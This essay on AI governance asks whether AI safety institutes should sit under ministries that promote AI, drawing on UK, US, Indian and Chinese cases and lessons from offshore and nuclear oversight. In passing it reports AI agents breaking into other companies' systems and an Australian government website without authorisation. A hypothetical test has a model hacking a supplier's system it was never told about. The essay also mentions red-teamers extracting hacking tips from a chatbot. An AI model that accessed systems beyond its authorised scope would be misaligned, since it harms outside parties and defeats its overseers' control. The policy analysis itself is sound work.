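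India's ministry of electronics and information technology runs the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The original budget allocated 44 per cent of this to computing power and 20 crore rupees, or 0.2 per cent, to "safe and trusted AI", the heading that now covers the country's safety institute. The government announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies.

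On 1 March 2024 India's ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Founders and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement. Its guidelines of November 2025 recommended against a new AI law for the time being and listed "Innovation over Restraint" among their principles.

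### China's separate gatekeeper

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the science ministry and the state planning commission promote the AI industry, while the Cyberspace Administration decides whether companies may release a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can demand details of the training data and suspend a service.

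Promotion and safety oversight are less separate than they look on an organisation chart. The planning commission and both ministries signed the 2023 rules together with the Cyberspace Administration, and the rules commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. A draft from April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data was truthful. The final version called for effective measures to improve its truthfulness, and exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public.

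Much of this "security" is also political. A service must avoid content that threatens the state or the Communist Party's authority, and checking for such content is different from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China therefore shows that a government can put AI approval outside the ministries that promote AI, but it offers little evidence on whether doing so produces good safety work.

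### The new names of 2025

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. He said the change was a logical next step that would help "unleash AI" and grow the economy. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

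The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Kyle's announcement presented the narrower safety work as a contribution to growth, and critics feared that harms to individuals would get less attention. The AI Security Institute continued to work on the dangers that had led to its creation, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend.

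In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The old institute could not limit them, because its standards and testing agreements were voluntary. The official purpose of the change was to use Commerce's expertise to evaluate AI systems and find weaknesses in American and foreign ones.

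The 2025 remit kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also included the duties to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance in standards, so Lutnick's reform moved the body towards promotion more clearly than Kyle's did. The body's name changed again in 2026, but NIST's current list of duties is almost word for word the one Lutnick published, with "SI" in place of "AI".

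### The White House accord and the new coordinator

Trump next signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signing followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord's main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to ensure that their tools do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.

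The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. Trump presented it as "tremendous self-policing" by the industry. The meeting that produced it also dealt with expanding the industry, and Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

Five days later he created a federal coordinator. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

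The force's stated task is to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump added that the technology would protect the interests of all Americans, and he made the force responsible for dealing with consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies. But he announced no power for it to inspect companies or enforce the accord. The force does include a regulator, since Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, but the president can now dismiss that agency's members over policy.

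Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has said the force will study existing law and what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators and companies developed risk models together. But financial regulators could also require banks to use the results, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking closer control of the testing centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring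 the centre's leaders closer to AI policymakers. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thought that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge would make decisions on model safety more secret and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expected that the centre's closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The move would not separate testing from promotion. Trump's export order requires the commerce secretary to consult Kratsios's office about the programme, so Kratsios, one of the testers' new managers, also has a role in promoting AI sales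 abroad.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing was for if companies were also supposed to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. The administration answered part of the question on 3 December, when members of the force met the accord's signatories. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee at each company review its compliance by that date. The White House announced no inspections by CAISSI and no penalty for missing the dates.

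## Whether the offshore and nuclear lessons apply to AI ministries

Critics of AI ministries can make almost the same argument that reformers made about MMS and NISA:

1. Prime ministers, investors and the press judge the ministry by how fast AI investment and use grow.
2. Safety work can slow that growth.
3. When the two conflict, one minister or official settles the matter.
4. People outside the ministry cannot see what it gave up.
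5. So the ministry gives safety less weight than the public would want.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a minister who fears being blamed for a disaster might give safety great weight in private. The first four steps show only that neglecting safety is easy and hard to detect.

### What AI ministries have done so far

Governments give their AI ministries growth targets, such as Britain's plan to increase public computing power twentyfold. In February 2025 the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the safety institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic. There seems to be no published evidence on how these ministries reward their staff, for example whether officials who attract data centres are promoted faster than those who test models.

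British ministers also get credit for safety work. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, called the AI Security Institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind and suggested that King Charles recommend it to the heads of AI companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful systems. People can also count the institute's results, unlike the blowouts that rig inspections prevent. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, its roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and they published their findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after its announcement. Ministers are therefore less likely to neglect safety work than MMS was. But the institute earns this credit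 for finding flaws, and ministers might be less pleased if it delayed a product.

Safety work has already held companies back. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (July 2026) that American export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models in June. OpenAI had also made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. David Sacks, who still advises President Trump on technology, linked the success of a new Chinese model to America "tying itself in knots".

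These cases confirm that safety can conflict with growth, but they are also evidence against the critics' conclusion, because the administration restrained the leading AI companies even while it was vigorously promoting AI. The Commerce Department normally administers export controls, so a department that promotes AI exports can also block them.

The conflict between promotion and safety regulation may shrink over a longer period. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that regulation in medicine, transport and food helps innovation because it makes products safe to use. Bowen and Ponangi report the worry that nuclear power could lose public support if the NRC is weakened. But a minister who signs an investment deal this year will probably have left office before the public loses confidence in AI.

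The British AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department, so one official, the technology secretary, can settle most conflicts between promotion and safety. In Washington, the hard cases have gone to the White House. Trump settled the terms of the 30-day review, and by July 2026 his chief of staff was considering a proposal for a new AI regulator that the treasury secretary had helped to develop. When AI matters this much to a government, its leader will probably decide the biggest disputes wherever the testers work. The ministry's structure matters more for smaller decisions that never reach the leader, such as which model to test next or how firmly to word a finding.

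Outsiders see only some of this work. British testers sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and Mint's columnist wrote that they discuss their worries behind closed doors and that many want the government to intervene more. Companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such agreements, but the agreements can also hide findings that the department chose not to press. The institute does publish research and gives away its testing software, Inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, calls the free software a partial safeguard because outsiders could keep using it if the institute changed. The American testing centre has been less open since it stopped publishing its reports.

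No public record shows an AI ministry suppressing a particular safety finding to protect a deal. The closest documented cases are decisions about what safety bodies work on, such as Britain's removal of bias from the institute's remit. Ministers made those decisions openly and could defend them to voters. The lack of a known case is still weak reassurance, because the account of NISA officials dropping the Jogan tsunami question came out only after the Fukushima accident, when investigators could question them.

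Spending is also a poor guide to whether a ministry neglects safety. India's AI mission budgeted far more for computing power than for safety, but computers cost far more than testers.

### Where AI differs from oil and reactors

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has many uses, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that comparing unlike technologies can still be useful because it can show which policies will not work. The domestic lessons she collects concern risk thresholds, audits, incident reports, liability and strong outside oversight. They do not include separating the regulator from the promoter, so these scholars seem to have paid little attention to the lesson that Congress drew in 1974 and Japan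 in 2012.

The most obvious difference is that most AI safety bodies have no power to refuse anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats this as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. A ministry cannot press an inspector to approve a model if the company needs nobody's approval. This weakens the comparison with MMS for now, except in the European Union and South Korea, where the bodies that promote AI also enforce an AI law.

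But a ministry that promotes AI also helps decide whether safety bodies should ever get such powers. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that voluntary cooperation with companies may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. The department that would presumably draft Labour's promised rules is also trying to attract the companies those rules would bind. If the joint mandate does harm in Britain, it may therefore do so mainly by delaying a law.

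The financial incentives also differ. MMS funded part of its budget from its collections, whereas a technology ministry's budget does not grow when a company builds a data centre. Ministers still want the announcement and the jobs, and rivalry with China gives them a stronger reason to favour growth than offshore leasing did. The National Interest (2025) published an argument that the United States, because it faces a great-power rival, should learn from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and build a central regulatory system that encourages commercial development. But that act created the joint mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

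Rivalry does not always favour quick release. The June restrictions stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Both measures could reduce misuse, but they also protected an American lead, and withholding the models would have made outside testing harder.

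Closeness to developers brings access and expertise. In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos. Its attack team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then passed what it learned to the company. A hostile inspector might not have had such early access. This benefit resembles the argument for keeping related tasks in one agency, but it only supports closeness to the companies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that testers can work with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating, but they also see a case for combining the two jobs because the rules would be technically sounder. Neither arrangement requires the testers to work for the ministry that promotes the companies.

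Good relations did not guarantee access either. Anthropic did not give its later Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

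The science of AI safety is young. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators lack expertise and information. It therefore recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing more specific rules later. Principles leave officials more discretion. Because MMS had a written rule on shear rams, investigators could show that its engineer had not applied it. Under broad principles, an official can give in to pressure and accept a developer's safeguards as adequate without breaking any rule, which strengthens the case for protecting officials from that pressure.

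It is also a reason not to fix too much in law now. Congress or Parliament could design a commission around today's dangers and give it tests that would be useless in three years. Schuett and colleagues also think developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, so a regulator that had little contact with them would learn slowly.

AI failures can also cross borders easily. In a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan cited an OpenAI agent that had obtained information from an Australian government website without authorisation. The people evacuated around Fukushima lived in the country that had licensed the plant, but with AI, one country may get the jobs and taxes while people elsewhere suffer part of the harm. Even an honest ministry therefore has a reason to give that harm too little weight. Separating the safety body from the ministry would not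 solve this, because a national commission also answers to national politicians.

### Five remedies

The proposals for AI oversight fall into five broad kinds.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Safety gets its own law, budget and decision-makers | Years of legislation, scarce experts, a risk of excessive caution | Capture, and a government that starves or overrules it |
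| Safety body under another minister | The growth minister cannot settle a conflict alone | Less daily contact with AI policy staff | The prime minister or president still decides |
| Protections inside the ministry | Pressure becomes easier to see | Little money, but companies may share less | The minister still sets the remit and can ignore findings |
| Outside auditors | More testers, sooner | Fees, and more people with access to secrets | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
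| Existing sector regulators | Legal powers and knowledge of each industry are already there | Every regulator needs AI experts | Dangers in a general model before anyone applies it |

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a statutory commission of about five members for the United States that could investigate companies, require reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models or be funded by the companies. He would like it to be independent but thinks the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible. As a substitute, the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

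The NRC shows what could happen without such protection. Three serving officials told E&E News (*How the NRC lost its independence*) that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. ProPublica counted 443 people leaving the agency and 57 joining it between January 2025 and February 2026. An AI commission could lose its experts even faster, because it would compete for them with rich companies.

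Other countries do not face the American constitutional problem, but independence alone would not be enough there either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest rating on this point only to bodies that have both guaranteed independence and broad legal powers. If Britain made its institute independent without giving it powers, the institute could still only advise.

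A government can quickly move a safety body under another minister where no statute fixes the body's place. British ministers could probably move the AI Security Institute to the Home Office without an act of Parliament. They have already given it some links outside its department. The Home Office works with the institute's criminal misuse team, and the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

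A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposes a more radical version. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that must approve advanced systems before companies deploy them, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress. A cabinet department would be in a strong position to oppose the Commerce Department, but the president could normally dismiss its head at will.

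A different minister may want AI for other reasons. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses. A home secretary who wants AI tools for the police has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them, even though announcing new data centres is not part of the job.

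Britain already has a few protections inside the ministry. A UK government disclosure describes limits on the private investments of the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, which took effect when he was appointed in 2023. Ministers also explain decisions to Parliament, although they can do so after the decision is made. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain the institute's new name ten days after announcing it.

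On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day. This shows that a body inside a ministry can address the head of government publicly, but not that the directors could have published a letter their department disliked.

Stronger protections would include a fixed term for the director, a budget that Parliament votes on separately, and a deadline for publishing findings with only trade secrets and dangerous details removed. A minister can withdraw any of these unless they are set in law.

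An American draft bill shows that a testing body can gain legal security while the joint mandate for promotion and safety grows stronger. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that the bill would establish the testing centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its present budget. But the centre would stay in the Commerce Department and write voluntary standards, while its parent agency, NIST, would jointly lead the promotion of American AI standards abroad.

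*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy those regulators' services. Competition would encourage the private regulators to invent better methods. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system might cover. Companies might prefer the least strict regulator, so the government would have to check results closely and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short.

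In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk industries. They warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit may be lenient in order to be hired again. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests and leave audits of management and security largely to private firms. Even with this split, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The study describes how industries divide auditing between public and private bodies but does not measure which division prevents the most accidents.

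*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests ways to keep auditors from being captured by the companies they audit. Auditors' staff would have to sell their shares in AI companies, people who recently worked for those companies could not sit on auditors' boards, and the proportion of staff with industry experience would be capped. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that requiring audits without sound institutions to carry them out could invite capture. Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract would have a similar conflict of interest.

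The proposal that reached Trump's chief of staff would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would take the vetting of AI models away from the Commerce Department, but it would also give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. It might therefore end the joint mandate but make regulatory capture more likely.

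The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that many risks depend on how a system works in practice rather than on the abilities of the underlying model. A medicines regulator is better placed than a technology ministry to judge an AI tool that recommends treatment, and it has no duty to attract AI investment. However, some sector regulators also have growth aims. Britain's energy regulator, for instance, is supposed to enable competition and innovation as well as protect consumers.

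Dividing the work among many bodies also leaves each with fewer experts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that police forces cannot each build the skill to evaluate general-purpose AI, and proposes that one independent body decide when there is enough evidence for them to use it. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* describes a bill in Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for foundation models. The commission would have to work on the rules with the commerce secretary and the White House science office, which both promote AI.

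Legal protections inside the ministry may give a body that only tests and advises most of what a commission would, because only its findings need protecting. They would not be enough for a body that can stop a release, because a minister could overrule its decisions without suppressing its findings.

### A safety finding the week before a deal

Suppose a foreign developer has agreed to build a £10 billion data centre in a country whose safety institute tests the developer's models. The prime minister will announce the deal on the day the developer releases a new model. A week before, testers ask the model to repair one company's software, and in three of 40 runs it also breaks into a supplier's system that nobody had mentioned. The developer blames an ambiguous instruction. It would take three weeks to find out whether that is the cause.

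In an invented example, testers put the chance that a suspected flaw in an AI model is real at 10 per cent. If it is real, releasing the model now will do £500 million of damage, which a three-week delay would prevent. The expected damage is £50 million and the delay would cost the developer £30 million in sales, so the developer should wait.

The technology secretary also has to consider the risk of losing the data centre. If asking for a delay has a 1 per cent chance of driving it away, and the centre is worth its full £10 billion to the country, the request has an expected cost of another £100 million. On that reckoning the release should go ahead. But the country's real gain is probably much smaller than the headline figure, and the developer has a strong incentive to hint that it might walk away. If half the damage would happen abroad, the secretary may also count only £25 million of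 it.

Officials responsible only for safety could make the opposite mistake, demanding a delay even if the chance of a flaw were 1 per cent, when the delay would cost £30 million and the expected damage would be £5 million. How to weigh these costs is a political choice, but the 10 per cent estimate of the chance of a flaw should not be, and people who want the deal should not be able to lower it.

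Officials in an ordinary ministry might put a deal ahead of a safety finding without lying. The institute's director could report the finding to the secretary's office on a Friday, and an adviser could reasonably ask for the test to be repeated before anyone contacts the developer's board. If the repeat finishes two weeks after the deal is announced, no document will show that anyone chose the deal over the finding.

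If the institute is inside the ministry but protected by law, its director has a fixed term and must send the finding, with its estimate, to the developer and the chair of a parliamentary committee within 48 hours. After 30 days the institute must publish a summary and the date on which the secretary learned of the finding. The adviser can still ask for another test, but cannot keep the finding quiet while it runs. The secretary can go ahead with the deal, knowing that the public will find out. The release is delayed only if the developer agrees to wait. If access is voluntary, the developer may also show the institute less of its next model.

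If the institute is under the home secretary, its finding goes to a minister who has no investment to announce. The two ministers disagree, and by Monday the prime minister has both arguments in writing. He could keep the ceremony and ask the developer to hold the model back for three weeks. Or he could decide that a 10 per cent chance does not justify the embarrassment, and the public might never learn that he was asked. If the Home Office wants the same model for the police, the home secretary may not raise the matter at all.

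**With a statutory commission,** the developer had to submit the model for testing before release. On Monday the five commissioners vote three to two to delay the release for three weeks, and publish their reasons. They need emergency powers to do this, because an ordinary procedure with notice and hearings would not finish by Thursday. The developer can appeal to a court. The technology secretary can truthfully say that the commission made the decision, and can go ahead with the data centre, which does not depend on the model's release date.

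If the apparent flaw turns out to be a fault in the test, the developer will have lost £30 million for nothing, and other investors may notice. The legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the commission to consider costs as well as harms, as Sunstein suggests for its rules. The commissioners who voted for the delay may also suffer for it later. If their terms are renewable, as in Japan, the government whose announcement they spoiled will decide whether to reappoint them.
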